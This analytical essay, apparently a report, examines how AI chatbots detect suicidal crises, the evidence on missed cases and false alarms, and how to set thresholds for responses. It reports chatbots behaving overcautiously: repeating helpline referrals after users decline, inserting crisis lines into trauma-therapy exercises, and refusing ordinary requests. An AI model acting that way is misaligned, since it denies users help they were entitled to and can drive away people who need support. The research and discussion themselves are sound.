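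Psychiatric patients are at much higher risk of suicide than the general public, which should make prediction easier. *Meta-Analysis of Longitudinal Cohort Studies of Suicide Risk Assessment among Psychiatric Patients* (Large, Kaneson and colleagues, 2016) pooled 37 studies that had sorted such patients into higher-risk and lower-risk groups. About 5% of the high-risk patients died by suicide over roughly five years. They accounted for 56% of the suicides, so nearly half of those who died had been in the lower-risk group. Saltz and Leibowicz quote an estimate similar to the 5% from Robert Litman, a founder of the first suicide prevention centre, who said from experience that three or four of every hundred people at high risk die by suicide over the next couple of years.

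The most relevant meta-analysis for chatbots, *Association between Suicidal Ideation and Suicide* (McHugh, Corderoy and colleagues, 2019), combined 71 studies and looked at suicidal thoughts alone. Of the people who later died by suicide, 41% had expressed suicidal thoughts when researchers or clinicians asked about them. Among people who expressed such thoughts, 3.9% of psychiatric patients later died by suicide, compared with 0.3% of people outside psychiatric settings. ChatGPT's users probably resemble the non-psychiatric group more, though someone who raises suicide unprompted may differ from someone who answers a question about it.

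Clinicians' unaided judgement isn't much better. *Expert Evaluation and the Limits of Human Feedback* (Jafari, Rust and colleagues, 2026) cites a meta-analysis that found it only marginally better than chance. *Evaluating safeguarding in multi-turn conversations with AI assistants* (Peart, Hafner and Rocher, 2026) cites a study of 1,538 people who died by suicide within 12 months of contact with mental health services. At the final contact, staff had judged 88% of them to be at low or no immediate risk. Some of those judgements may have been correct at the time, since a person's risk can change within months. But a company that hopes to forecast deaths from chat messages would have to do much better than professionals who had met the patient.

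The National Institute for Health and Care Excellence (NICE) writes clinical guidance for England. Its 2022 guideline *Self-harm* tells staff not to use risk assessment tools and scales to predict suicide or repeated self-harm, or to decide who should be offered treatment. Nor should they sort patients into low, medium and high risk for those purposes. The guideline tells staff to assess instead what the person needs and how to keep them safe.

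### Recognising distress in the present

A chatbot company could reply that none of this matters much, because its system isn't meant to predict deaths. A user who writes that they want to die should get a caring answer and a helpline number, whether or not they would ever attempt suicide. Doctors treat pain without first determining whether it will prove fatal. On this view, the system should detect current distress, and it is right to flag the divorced man because he could use some support.

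This is a good reply, and it is consistent with NICE's advice to start from a person's needs. It is a weaker defence of messaging a relative or calling the police, because those steps make sense only if the user may act soon. If a company uses its system's flags as evidence of acute risk, testing the system on statements is the wrong test. A clinical assessment soon after the flag, as in the Sona study, would be a better one.

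The reply also limits what companies can claim about preventing deaths. If the target is distress, the 1.2 million people in OpenAI's estimate are people who may need support, and most of them would have survived without being flagged. The estimate is therefore almost no guide to how many deaths the system could prevent.

### How far clinicians agree

When there is no later event to check a flag against, the reference standard is usually a clinician's opinion. Clinicians agree fairly well on whether a user is at risk, but much less on what a chatbot should do about it.

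OpenAI published a figure for the harder question, whether a response is desirable. Its psychiatrists and psychologists reviewed more than 1,800 model responses in serious mental health situations and agreed 71% to 77% of the time. Two raters choosing at random with equal odds would agree half the time, and correcting for this gives agreement of 0.42 to 0.54, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. If the raters approved 70% of responses, chance agreement would be 58%, and the corrected range would fall to between 0.31 and 0.45. OpenAI did not publish the share of responses they approved. The review also doesn't estimate how often clinicians agree that a user is in crisis, because nobody asked them that.

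Jafari and colleagues looked more closely at the disagreement about responses by having three psychiatrists rate 360 replies from four language models to invented messages about mental health. After practising with the rating scales together for 90 minutes, each psychiatrist scored every reply from 1 to 5 on eight factors, including the severity of potential harm, empathy, and how clearly the chatbot stated its limits.

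Only about 27% of the variation in the three raters' scores reflected differences between the replies, and the rest came from the raters. On average, scores for replies about suicidal thoughts differed from the raters' mean by 0.60 points, compared with 0.46 for replies about ADHD. Only replies about hallucinations produced as much disagreement as those about suicide. Reliability may be low partly because the replies were all fairly good and so differed little in quality.

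But the disagreement was also consistent, which suggests that more practice would not have removed it. The first psychiatrist gave priority to whether a reply could hurt someone, the second to whether it would lead the user to seek help, and the third to whether it suited the user's culture and circumstances. The third gave a high score for boundaries only if the chatbot said outright that it was an AI and not a professional. When the first psychiatrist gave a reply 4 out of 5 for boundaries, the third gave it 2 in 96% of cases, so averaging their scores would produce a 3 that reflected neither opinion.

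Agreement is higher on the easier question of whether risk is present at all. In *Risk Governance for Generative AI Mental Health Support* (Areias, Botelho and colleagues, 2026), five licensed psychologists read 662 simulated conversations and marked any message that showed a risk of self-harm or of harm to others. Their agreement, again on a scale where 1 is perfect, was 0.79 for whole conversations, 0.60 for individual turns, and 0.43 for whether the chatbot had responded appropriately. When more than one psychologist saw risk in a conversation, they placed its start at exactly the same turn 61% of the time and more than one turn apart 25% of the time.

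Real conversations may be harder to classify. In *Suicide- and Crisis-Risk Detection Using Large Language Models in Mental-Health Chatbots*, Weber and colleagues (2026) had five clinical experts independently label 200 segments from a deployed mental health chatbot. The experts disagreed substantially, and the software's errors tended to be on the segments where they disagreed. On those segments, an error may mean only that the software's label matched the one chosen by a minority of the experts.

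The rule for combining psychologists' opinions can also change the measured accuracy. Areias and colleagues counted a conversation as risky if even one psychologist thought so, because they considered a miss worse than a false alarm. When they used a majority vote instead, their detection system's PPV for harm to others fell from 84% to 55%, although it had flagged the same conversations. The results for self-harm, the target that matters here, barely changed, which is somewhat reassuring, at least for simulated conversations.

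The problem remains when a language model is the judge. In *aipsy-judge*, Claude marked 30.8% of the crisis turns as badly handled and Gemini marked 9.7%. The study compared them with a single psychologist who had also helped design the test, so it gives stronger evidence that the models differ than it does about which one is right.

### Why missed crises are hard to count

False alarms are easy to find because someone can read the flagged conversations. Finding missed crises means reading the unflagged conversations, and there are far more of them. Checking only the flagged ones leads to what medical researchers call verification bias. If only people who test positive get a full examination, the test appears to miss almost no one.

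Suppose a system flags 1,000 of a million conversations, and reviewers find that 600 of the flags are true crises. The PPV is 60%. If 1 in 10,000 of the unflagged conversations is also a crisis, the system has missed about 100 and its sensitivity is 86%. If that rate is 1 in 1,000, the system has missed about 1,000 and its sensitivity is 38%. Reviewing the flagged conversations would give the same result in both cases, so someone would have to read several thousand unflagged ones to tell the cases apart.

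*Real-world use and evaluation of a generative AI chatbot* illustrates this limit. It covers 2,035 real conversations with a chatbot that answers questions for people with Parkinson's disease. Reviewers read 224 of them, chosen because AI screening had flagged them or users had left negative feedback, and found three with explicit suicidality in which the chatbot had failed to escalate. The 1,811 conversations they did not read could contain more such cases.

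Re-reading a system's apparent errors helps, but it can make the system look more accurate than it is. In *A machine learning approach to identifying suicide risk*, a team re-read 65 text-based counselling sessions in which the software had disagreed with the counsellor. Of 33 apparent false alarms, the team rated 13 as higher risk. Of 32 apparent misses, it rated only 17 as higher risk. The counsellor's label therefore looked wrong in 28 of the 65 sessions, which is a lot for a reference standard. But because the team re-read only the disagreements, any session in which the software and the counsellor made the same mistake still counts as a success.

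Suicide risk is sometimes concealed, as MindSite News' *Chatbot Safety* (2026) points out, and screening messages cannot identify a user who never mentions it. Patients hold things back even from doctors. Peart and colleagues cite a study of 35 consultations with British GPs in which only four patients raised everything they had meant to discuss. They also describe an experiment in which people who believed that a virtual interviewer was fully automated reported less fear of disclosing personal matters than people who believed a human was operating it. Users might therefore tell a chatbot things they would hide from a clinician, but they may become more guarded once they know that it can alert a relative.

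### The Ash audit

Stamatis and colleagues made the most thorough published attempt to count missed crises in real use. They used 20,000 conversations with Ash, Slingshot AI's mental health app, from users who had agreed to share their data for research. Half the conversations were from September 2025 and half from December. Four of the six authors work for the company.

Ash has two layers of protection. The chatbot can respond to signs of suicidal thoughts or self-harm by giving the user crisis resources such as the 988 line. Separately, a classifier screens the user's messages and can trigger a banner with the same kind of information. The classifier uses a fast model to flag anything possibly relevant, then a slower language model to check those flags.

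To look for crises the classifier had missed, the researchers had another language model judge each conversation four times. If it flagged possible suicidal thoughts or self-harm and the classifier had not, two psychologists read the conversation, and a third settled any disagreement. In September, one positive judgment was enough to send a conversation to the psychologists. This gave them more work than they could keep up with, so in December the researchers required at least three positive judgments out of four.

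| | September | December |
|---|---|---|
| Conversations | 10,000 | 10,000 |
| Flagged by the judge | 576 | 224 |
| Of those, caught by the classifier | 300 | 156 |
| Sent to psychologists | 276 | 68 |
| Confirmed suicidal thoughts or self-harm | 45 | 35 |
| Confirmed, with no crisis resources given | 3 | 0 |

The classifier missed 80 confirmed cases. Among the conversations that the judge flagged, it caught 456 of 536, or 85%. That figure is an upper limit, because nobody checked whether some of the 456 were false alarms. In 77 of the 80 missed cases, the chatbot had given crisis resources on its own, which is a strong argument for having two layers.

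All three remaining cases involved self-harm without suicidal intent. One user made an ambiguous reference at the very end of a conversation. Another promised to contact a person but did not receive a hotline number until two conversations later. The third calmed down during the conversation and later left positive feedback. This user had received crisis resources a week before the conversation and received them again three days after it. Counting the third case as a failure is strict, and it shows how crude the measure is, because whether a conversation includes a phone number doesn't determine whether it is helpful.

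Stamatis and colleagues report a failure rate of 0.38%, or 3 of the 800 conversations that the judge flagged. But the psychologists found no suicidal thoughts or self-harm in 264 of those 800, so these should not count as crises that Ash handled well. Excluding them raises the rate to 0.56%, if all 456 of the classifier's detections were real. Counting only the 80 cases that psychologists confirmed raises it to 3.75%. All of these rates are low, but they depend on the judge, because psychologists never saw conversations that both the judge and the classifier missed. Stamatis and colleagues therefore called their miss rate a lower bound in an earlier version of the paper.

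The later version includes a better check, based on the random sample of 600 conversations that produced the 54.5% PPV given earlier. Psychologists read the conversations without knowing what the judge or the classifier had decided. Six contained suicidal thoughts or self-harm. The judge had flagged all six, and the chatbot had given crisis resources in each. With no failures in the 600 conversations, the true failure rate is probably below 0.5% of all conversations, by the rule of three.

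That limit is much less reassuring than it looks, because only 1% of the conversations contained suicidal thoughts or self-harm. Failures in 0.5% of all conversations would mean failures in half of the relevant ones. Calculating directly from the six cases gives a similar result. The 95% confidence interval for the judge's sensitivity runs from 54% to 100%, and the chatbot's record of six out of six has the same interval. Ash may well be very reliable, but six cases are too few to establish that.

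Showing that failures occur in fewer than 5% of crises would take about 60 crises with no failures. Finding that many would mean reading around 6,000 random conversations at Ash's prevalence, or 40,000 at a prevalence of 0.15%. A company with hundreds of millions of users could pay for this, but it would also need a way to protect the privacy of the people whose conversations it sampled.

Stamatis and colleagues also used their combined results to estimate that the whole set of 20,000 contained 3 to 5.5 failures. The calculation assumes that the conversations the judge missed went wrong about as often as those it caught. The missed conversations probably went wrong more often, since a message too obscure for one language model is likely to be hard for another. The audit is still better evidence than any test with invented messages, and no maker of a general-purpose chatbot has published anything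 as detailed about its own misses.

### Indirect language and long conversations

One Ash user invented a code in which shapes and symbols stood for self-harm and colours for levels of danger. When the user later wrote only in the code, the classifier did not trigger because the messages never explicitly mentioned self-harm. The chatbot had retained the symbols' meanings and gave crisis resources.

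Most people are vague in more ordinary ways, and models respond less well to vague statements than to plain ones. Peart and colleagues cite a test in which DeepSeek-R1 responded appropriately to 96.1% of explicit expressions of suicidal thoughts but only 51.9% of implicit ones. In another test, recognising the risk required understanding cultural references. GPT-4o mini acknowledged the risk in 5.6% of responses, GPT-4o in 8.3%, and GPT-5, the newest of the three, in 41.7%.

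Peart and colleagues then tested whether it matters how a user spreads out warning signs. With three experienced community mental health support workers, they wrote nine scenarios about depression, psychosis or domestic abuse. In each, a user asks for help with everyday tasks, such as replying to a friend or cooking with what is in the cupboard, and mentions five worrying details in passing. No single detail amounts to a crisis, but together they should prompt concern. The support workers decided what a good response would be, from gently suggesting support to putting the task aside.

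In one version, the user gave all five details in a single message at turn 21. In the other, the user mentioned them one at a time over the same conversation. The researchers ran more than 7,400 conversations with six models.

| Model | Met the standard, details together | Met the standard, details spread out |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5, Grok 4.3, DeepSeek V4, Llama 4 Maverick | 26–59% | 3–6% |
| Claude Sonnet 5, Claude Opus 5 | 68–97% | 59–87% |

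Because the details were the same in both versions, the drop must come from how the user presented them. The four weaker models almost never met the standard when the user mentioned things gradually, as many people do. The Claude models' results show that this failure is avoidable. The test also includes psychosis and domestic abuse, which fall outside the definition of a crisis used here, and it scored only the models' replies. A company that also runs a separate classifier could do better than its model does alone if the classifier keeps track of earlier warning signs.

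Length by itself may not be the problem. Areias and colleagues tested their detection system on 400 of their simulated conversations and found that it did no worse on those of 11 to 18 turns than on those of up to 10. Only 47 conversations were longer, too few to say much about. Nine of the ten researchers work for Sword Health, the company that built the system and paid for the study. The results probably differ from those of Peart and colleagues because of the subject matter. Peart's users were asking about pasta, while the simulated patients had come to talk about their mental health, so their warning signs appeared among other remarks about how they felt.

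Even when a system recognises a crisis, it can do so late. Areias and colleagues' system flagged 92% of the conversations in which at least one psychologist saw risk, but only 57% of the individual risky turns. In 55% of the risky conversations it first reacted at the same turn as the psychologists, and in 21% it reacted two or more turns later. A study that scores whole conversations counts a late flag as a success, though two more exchanges before the system reacts could matter for a user at acute risk.

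Results depend heavily on how the test defines a miss. *InvisibleBench* (Madad, 2025) tested four models on 17 scenarios in which people caring for a relative gave both open and masked signs of crisis. The best, Claude Sonnet 4.5, scored 44.8% for crisis detection. Anthropic had reported that the same model responded appropriately in 78% of the company's own long test conversations. Madad's test was small, used a language model as the grader and covered models that companies have since replaced, so its low scores are weak evidence about current chatbots.

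Chatbots also miss crises when they notice a hint of risk but don't ask about it. In *AI Chatbot Suicide Risk Detection and Response* (2026), three clinicians each rated the same 90 conversations between a chatbot and a simulated user. In only 4 of the 270 ratings, they marked the chatbot down as potentially harmful for failing to notice possible risk. In 144, they marked it down for failing to find out whether the user was having suicidal thoughts or was currently unsafe. A clinician would treat a vague remark as a reason to ask a direct question. The answer would often settle whether the user was thinking about suicide, which no classifier can determine from the hint alone.

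## What false alarms do to users

The harm from a false alarm comes from the response it triggers. The response can be as minor as a helpline number that a novelist scrolls past, or as serious as a police officer sent to the home of someone who was only describing a bad year.

| Response | What it costs someone who isn't in crisis | Can the user undo it? |
|---|---|---|
| Helpline number or banner | A moment's irritation, more if it keeps coming back | Yes, by ignoring it |
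| Reply from a more cautious model | A change of tone, and loss of the model the user chose | Partly, since later replies may come from the usual model |
| Refusal or ended conversation | The help the user came for, and perhaps a feeling of rejection | Partly, by starting again or going elsewhere |
| Human review | A stranger reads private messages | No |
| Notice to a relative | Worry for the relative, exposure for the user | No |
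| Police visit | Fear, and at worst detention or violence | No |

A false alarm does much more harm once another person is notified, because that person can't forget what they have read. Human review protects relatives from false alarms, but reviewers have to read the conversation first. In the earlier illustration, reviewers dismissed 80 of 95 false alarms, but strangers read the conversations of all 95 users. OpenAI warns the user before it notifies a Trusted Contact, so a wrongly flagged user has a chance to explain first.

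Even a helpline number becomes a burden when a chatbot keeps repeating it. *What do AI chatbots do after users decline therapeutic redirection* (Nepal, Heo and colleagues, 2026) tested 17 chatbots in 2,550 scripted conversations. A simulated user disclosed suicidal thoughts, declined up to ten referrals, then asked to talk about medieval history. All the chatbots gave a referral at the start. Claude Opus 5.5 almost always stopped giving them after the first refusal, while Gemini 3.7 Flash continued through an average of 9.94 out of ten refusals. After the user changed the subject, 54% of conversations contained another referral.

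Persistence may be right for the people these scripts imitated. But a chatbot that won't accept "no" from a user in crisis may also not accept it from a user it has wrongly flagged, who gains nothing from repeated helpline numbers. The researchers tested the models without the extra instructions and safety layers that companies add to their apps, so the apps may behave differently.

### False alarms and flags handled badly

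Users may complain about a helpline message because the flag was wrong or because the reply was poor. A student who gets a crisis message while writing an essay on suicide has had a false alarm. A suicidal man who gets the same message three times and feels brushed off was flagged correctly but needs a better reply. A stricter threshold would help the student, but it might leave the man with no response at all.

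*AI Safety Training Can be Clinically Harmful*, a 2026 study, gives a fairly clear example of false alarms. It tested language models on exercises from prolonged exposure, a trauma therapy in which patients relive a memory and learn that they can bear the distress. It counted 274 cases in which models inserted crisis lines or advice about emergency services where this was clinically inappropriate. Gemini accounted for 139 of them and Claude Sonnet for 2, so the problem is probably avoidable. The count does not measure harm to patients, but these interruptions could undermine the treatment as well as annoy users.

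Here too, the share of alerts that count as false depends on the target. In the Sona study, Glasner and colleagues recorded 71 complete clinical assessments after alerts in the second phase, 50 prompted by a questionnaire and 21 by something said to the chatbot. In 30 of them, the participant answered "no" to every question about recent suicidal thoughts and past attempts. In another 40, the participant reported recent thoughts or a past attempt but no current thoughts of suicide, and the remaining assessment found acute risk. So 42% of the assessed alerts were false alarms if the target is any recent suicidal thoughts or past attempt, and 99% were if the target is acute risk.

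In the acute case, the participant told a clinician by text message about current suicidal thoughts and a concrete plan, and declined to make a safety plan. The clinician contacted the county crisis service, which sent police to check. In person, the participant denied any intent, and nobody took them to hospital. The record doesn't show whether the visit was unnecessary or the participant hid the truth from the police.

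### What users say about redirection

In *Seeking Late Night Life Lines*, Ajmani, Ghosh and colleagues (2025) surveyed 53 American adults who had turned to a chatbot in a mental health crisis, and interviewed 16 clinicians and advocates. They defined a crisis broadly, as an emotional state that overwhelms a person's usual ways of coping. Only four respondents said they had turned to the chatbot because of active suicidal thoughts.

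Of the 53 participants, 42 said they were satisfied with what they got. But none reported contacting a helpline afterwards, and one grew frustrated because the chatbot "mostly just kept telling me to call a helpline", then gave up and went to sleep. Ajmani and colleagues conclude that sending people to helplines can sometimes increase their distress. This is plausible, but it rests on a few remarks. The researchers did not collect transcripts, so nobody can check whether the helpline advice was a false alarm or a tactless answer to someone at real risk. They also recruited only people who had used AI in a crisis, through the website and newsletter of the charity Mental Health America, so people who tried a chatbot once and hated it may be missing.

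The experts in the study still wanted chatbots to refer people, but with more preparation first, such as asking who in the user's life might be supportive or helping the user practise how to raise the subject.

*Beyond the Single Turn* (Tang, Qian and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 32 people who used chatbots for mental health support, 13 of whom had experienced a refusal, and 21 mental health professionals. Participants rated example refusals on a seven-point scale from extremely harmful to extremely helpful. Users gave an average of 3.64 and professionals 4.07, both close to neutral. Participants expected the long-term effects (4.07) to be better than the short-term ones (3.49). The examples came from news stories and Reddit, where bad experiences are over-represented, so a more typical set of examples might have scored higher.

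Follow-up interviews with 6 of the users and 10 of the professionals gave more vivid accounts. Two users described false alarms unrelated to suicide. One had remarked that alcohol was more tiring with age, and the chatbot replied that it could not give medical advice. The other was exploring the ritual use of a prayer and was offended when the chatbot said it couldn't break curses. A third user remembered feeling ashamed the first time they got a refusal.

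A fourth user felt angry and sad, as if losing a friend, when ChatGPT refused to continue. In hindsight, they thought ChatGPT had been right to tell them to seek help, and wished they had listened sooner. They lived ten minutes from a hospital and a crisis centre, which made the advice easier to follow. Another user later saw the refusal as a machine trying to be safe, but still felt that nobody could help.

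A user's anger at the time is therefore poor evidence that a flag was wrong. The professionals mostly supported referral, though one said that users given only a crisis number might feel the AI was "hanging up on them".

### The argument about abrupt refusals

Ni and Yang (2025), in *Even GPT Can Reject Me*, call this feeling "abrupt refusal secondary harm" and propose a theory to explain it. People who confide in a chatbot can come to feel safe with it, in a way that resembles attachment to a person. A safety system then cuts off the conversation, often when the user is most distressed. In psychotherapy, ending treatment suddenly without a transition counts as abandonment and can revive old fears of rejection. A chatbot's refusal might do the same, leaving the user ashamed, more distressed and less willing to seek help again.

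One proposal is for chatbots to explain their limits before a sensitive subject comes up. When a limit applies, the chatbot would acknowledge the user's feelings, say that the limit is its own and not the user's fault, offer at least two options and help the user plan the next step.

Ni and Yang present this as a conceptual proposal. Their main example is a single anonymised social media post, and they did not test whether the gentler procedure works. They also accept that a chatbot and its user do not have a full therapeutic relationship, because they lack shared goals, informed consent and professional accountability. The argument depends on whether the bond is still strong enough that losing it would do lasting damage. Tang and colleagues' interviews suggest that a refusal can hurt like a rejection, but they don't show how long the hurt lasts or whether it changes what people do.

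Current models may also cut users off less often than the argument implies. In tests by Nepal and colleagues, 14 of the 17 chatbots offered to continue the conversation in at least 82% of their replies after a user declined help. The other three repeated the referral most often, so their users are more likely to complain about the repetition than about being cut off.

### Do users leave, or start to hide?

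ChatGPT's rerouting of sensitive conversations has drawn the loudest reaction so far. On 2 September 2025, OpenAI's *Building more helpful ChatGPT experiences for everyone* (2025) announced that these conversations would go to reasoning models, which work through a problem before they answer. By the end of the month, paying users were furious. Nield, in *OpenAI responds to furious ChatGPT subscribers*, reported that they could not turn the feature off or easily tell when a switch had happened. Nick Turley, the head of ChatGPT, replied that the switch was temporary and applied message by message, and that ChatGPT would say which model was active if asked (statement reproduced in Willison, 2025).

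The Decoder pointed out that OpenAI had first described the routing as a safeguard for acute distress, but Turley extended it to sensitive and emotional topics in general. Under the wider target, flagging a widow who talks about her husband's death is a correct detection, though she may still experience it as a false alarm.

Complaints do not show that users stopped using a chatbot. Wu (2026), in *The User Side of AI Model Lifecycles*, analysed posts on X under the hashtag #keep4o, where users campaigned to save GPT-4o, an older and warmer model. Of the 57,419 posts with interpretable content, 7.9% were mainly about routing, safety mechanisms and similar changes to the model, and only 2.3% were mainly about alternatives, such as other companies' models or access to older versions through OpenAI's developer interface. The posts came from about 6,270 accounts, a tiny fraction of ChatGPT's users,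 and would not include anyone who left without posting.

ChatGPT's user numbers kept growing over the following year, so users did not leave en masse. But with so many users, the total could easily have grown even if a small group had left, including the people who get most of the false alarms.

Users may also misjudge what has changed in a chatbot. *Empathy Is Not What Changed* (2026) scored 2,100 replies from three OpenAI models to 14 emotionally difficult scenarios. Measured empathy was the same in GPT-4o and the newer models, but the balance between caution and engagement shifted, so the coldness users described may have been caution. That would fit a complaint in *Expectation, Backlash, Recovery, and Excitement* (2026), a study of Reddit posts about new models, that safety updates were "blocking conversations I've had safely for months".

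At least one user, the one with the question about prayer, reportedly switched from ChatGPT to Gemini, which helped more readily.

Evidence that users respond to flags by concealing things is also thin. One user interviewed by Tang and colleagues preferred blunt refusals because they show that something in the message triggered the system. That feedback is as useful to someone trying to avoid the next flag as it is to an honest user. A professional in the same study said that after she escalated some clients' suicidal intent, they told her they would not share anything with her again in case she called the police. Therapists can try to repair the relationship afterwards, but she doubted that a chatbot could.

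Some people are guarded even before a system flags them. Saltz and Leibowicz report that many people hide suicidal thoughts because they fear involuntary hospitalisation. In *I've talked to ChatGPT about my issues last night* (2025), Reddit users worried that developers might read their chats, and one advised others not to discuss their deeper issues too openly. Purohit and Heuer's *A Conditional Companion* (2026) reports interviews with 20 people in Britain with mental health conditions, who often took responsibility for protecting their own privacy when using chatbots. One of Ajmani and colleagues' respondents disguised a question about their own condition by asking how to tell whether "a 41 year old woman" had undiagnosed bipolar disorder.

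None of these accounts compares people before and after a false alarm, or flagged users with similar unflagged ones. The claims that false alarms drive users away or teach them to hide how they feel therefore rest on testimony and plausible reasoning, not causal evidence. OpenAI could test these claims for banners fairly easily by showing a banner in a random half of the conversations that score just below its threshold, then comparing how many users in each half return and still talk about how they feel.

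### How concealment would lower sensitivity

If users do learn to hide, today's false alarms will cause missed crises later. Suppose, for illustration, that a system flags 99% of people who state a crisis plainly but only 52% of those who hint at it. If everyone in crisis writes plainly, its sensitivity is 99%. If one in ten has learned to hint instead, sensitivity becomes:

0.9 × 99% + 0.1 × 52% = 94.3%

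With 1.2 million people in crisis each week, missed crises would rise from 12,000 to about 68,000.

It is worse if users stop mentioning their crises, because tests based on transcripts can't detect the change. Suppose instead that one in five people in crisis no longer tells the chatbot about it. The system could still flag 99% of the crises that appear in transcripts, but it would find only 79% of the people in crisis. OpenAI's 0.15% estimate would fall to 0.12%, and the company might mistake this for an improvement in its users' mental health.

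The users the system flags most often are the most likely to learn to hide their thoughts from it. Many of them write about suicide because they think about it, so they are also more likely than others to be in crisis later. If they became slightly less open, sensitivity could fall more than if people who use ChatGPT for spreadsheets became much less open.

Some users tell only a chatbot about their suicidal thoughts. NPR's *She told no one about her agony except ChatGPT* (2026) describes a 29-year-old woman who confided in ChatGPT but not in her therapist, her parents or her best friend. A system that alerted someone might have broken her isolation, but knowing that it could do so might have kept her from saying anything.

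### Does raising the subject do harm?

Another worry is that mentioning suicide to someone who wasn't thinking about it could give them the idea. Researchers have studied this much more carefully than annoyance or concealment. *Does asking about suicide and related behaviours induce suicidal ideation?* (Dazzi, Gribble and colleagues, 2014) reviewed 13 studies of adults and adolescents, none of which found a statistically significant increase in suicidal thoughts among people who had been asked about them. A later meta-analysis, *The benefits and risks of asking research participants about suicide* (Blades, Stritzke and colleagues, 2018), found a small reduction in suicidal thoughts after people answered such questions or saw similar material.

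Some of this evidence is causal. In *Evaluating Iatrogenic Risk of Youth Suicide Screening Programs*, Gould, Marrocco and colleagues (2005) randomly assigned classes containing 2,342 New York high school students to a survey with or without questions about suicide. Two days later, 4.7% of students who had been asked about suicide reported suicidal thoughts since the survey, compared with 3.9% of the others, a difference that chance could easily explain. A trial this size could miss a real increase of one percentage point, but its results make a large effect unlikely.

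These studies concern questions, usually asked by researchers or clinicians to people who had agreed to take part. They provide little evidence about the effect of repeatedly giving a helpline number in a conversation, and none about messaging a user's parent. They do support asking a direct question before doing anything more drastic. Several people in Tang and colleagues' study wanted chatbots to ask what a user meant before refusing. In tests by Nepal and colleagues, 73% of first replies to a disclosure asked about the user's safety.

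Some people are glad to hear from a human even when they don't need help. Glasner and colleagues interviewed seven people who had triggered alerts in the Sona study. One, who had been talking about their history and was not in crisis, found the clinician's call "honestly a little heartwarming". Another thought better of the app because someone was watching over what they told it. But the calls surprised people, including some who remembered the warning that a clinician might phone. One felt uneasy about giving an emergency contact's number to a stranger who had called unexpectedly.

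Seven paid volunteers are too few to show how common these reactions are, and people who resented the call may have been less willing to discuss it. The study found that many participants kept using the app after an alert. But this was a mental health app with trained counsellors. Users might be less accepting of a general-purpose chatbot that contacted their sister after they asked for help with a short story.

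### Who bears the cost

False alarms mostly affect people who write about suicide without being in crisis. They usually interrupt the work of novelists and suicide researchers. They may do more harm to bereaved people, who could reasonably feel that the chatbot has mistaken their grief for a danger sign.

A system can also flag people with long-standing suicidal thoughts, like the divorced man in the earlier example, whenever they talk about their lives. A therapist who knows them would ask what had changed since last week. A chatbot that only recognises the words will give the same referral each time, possibly to care they already have. In the Sona study, clinicians reached 98 people after alerts, and 62 of them were already receiving mental health treatment or support.

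The same response can also harm one user much more than another. American crisis lines may trace a caller's location and send police if they judge the danger imminent. One disabled user told Tang and colleagues that this risk made the 988 line of very limited use to her. Saltz and Leibowicz heard similar fears about involuntary psychiatric holds, and noted that some minority groups face a higher risk of police violence. A helpline number may look like a threat to these users, and a police visit after a false alarm could put them in more danger than they were in before.

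Notifying relatives has its own risks, because family is often part of the problem. About 40% of Ajmani and colleagues' respondents had turned to the chatbot after a distressing event involving another person, such as a family fight or a partner's infidelity. One respondent's only support was the boyfriend they were having problems with. Another was distressed about being LGBTQ+, had not come out, and lived in a homophobic area. A third chose a chatbot because they feared other people's judgement, and a quarter because they did not want to be a burden.

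An adult can choose someone safe as their Trusted Contact, or not use the feature. A teenager with a linked account has less choice, since the notice goes to a parent. The notice leaves out the transcript, which protects some of the teenager's privacy, but a parent who learns only that something may be wrong will probably ask what it was.

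## Where to set the threshold for each response

An unneeded helpline number does far less harm than an unneeded police visit, so a company should require much stronger evidence of a crisis before sending the police than before showing the number. Each response therefore needs its own threshold, based on how much the response harms someone who isn't in crisis and how much it helps someone who is.

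### Trading missed crises for false alarms

Most detectors give each message or conversation a score, and the company chooses the score at which the system raises a flag. Lowering this threshold catches more crises but also causes more false alarms. Moving it doesn't make the detector better at distinguishing people who are in crisis from people who aren't.

A receiver operating characteristic (ROC) curve shows how one detector performs at every possible threshold. The vertical axis is sensitivity, and the horizontal axis is the share of users not in crisis whom the system flags. The curve starts in the bottom left corner, where the threshold is so high that the system flags nobody, and ends in the top right, where it flags everybody. A good detector's curve climbs steeply towards the top left corner, where the system would catch every crisis with no false alarms. Random guessing gives a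 straight diagonal line. The AUC, which measured how well the suicide prediction models ranked people, is the area under this curve.

When crises are rare, only the far left of the ROC curve is usable. With 800 million users and the illustrative prevalence of 0.15%, a threshold that flagged 5% of the users not in crisis would produce about 40 million false alarms a week. Two detectors can have the same AUC and still differ a lot at the low false positive rates a company would need.

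Each of the three filters that Nelson and colleagues tested would be a point on such a chart. On Verily's messages, NVIDIA's filter caught fewer crises than Verily's and raised more false alarms, so on that evidence Verily's is the better choice for any purpose. OpenAI's filter missed more than half the crises but raised the fewest false alarms. Whether it is better than Verily's depends on what happens after a flag.

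With a language model, the wording of the prompt can serve as the threshold. Weber and colleagues gave one model five prompts, each more sensitive than the last, and tested them on their 200 segments of real conversation from a mental health chatbot. As the prompts became more sensitive, the share of crises missed fell from 87% to 0% and the false alarm rate rose. The two most sensitive prompts caught 98.9% and 100% of crises. The model took less than a second on average, fast enough to check every message as it arrives.

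The perfect score may come from a small sample. A figure of 98.9% would be consistent with one miss in about 90 crises, and a system with a true miss rate of around 3% could still miss none in a sample that size. The miss rate is also hard to interpret without the false alarm rate, because a system that flags every segment misses nothing.

*Large language model performance versus human expert ratings* shows the trade-off in a model that sorted 100 transcripts from a German youth helpline by level of suicide risk. With no examples in the prompt, the model recognised 93% of the low-risk sessions but also rated about half of the higher-risk sessions as low-risk. With a few examples, it recognised only 50% of the low-risk sessions but rated just 8% of the higher-risk sessions as low-risk. The average of sensitivity and specificity was 0.71 for both prompts, so they look equally good on that measure,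 even though the first missed about half of the young people at higher risk.

The Ash audit gives some idea of the effect of a stricter threshold. Of the 576 conversations that its language model flagged in September, 318 had only one or two positive judgements out of four, so the December rule of at least three would have cut the flags by 55%. Stamatis and colleagues found that all three conversations in which the user got no crisis resources had at least three positive judgements, so the stricter rule would still have flagged every known failure. It might have missed some conversations in which a user was suicidal and Ash had already responded.

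### When acting does more good than harm

Let q be the probability that a particular user is in crisis. Let H be the harm a response does to someone who is not in crisis, and B the net benefit to someone who is. Acting brings an expected benefit of q × B and an expected harm of (1 − q) × H. It is worth acting when the benefit is larger:

q × B > (1 − q) × H

Rearranging for q gives the threshold:

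q > H ÷ (H + B)

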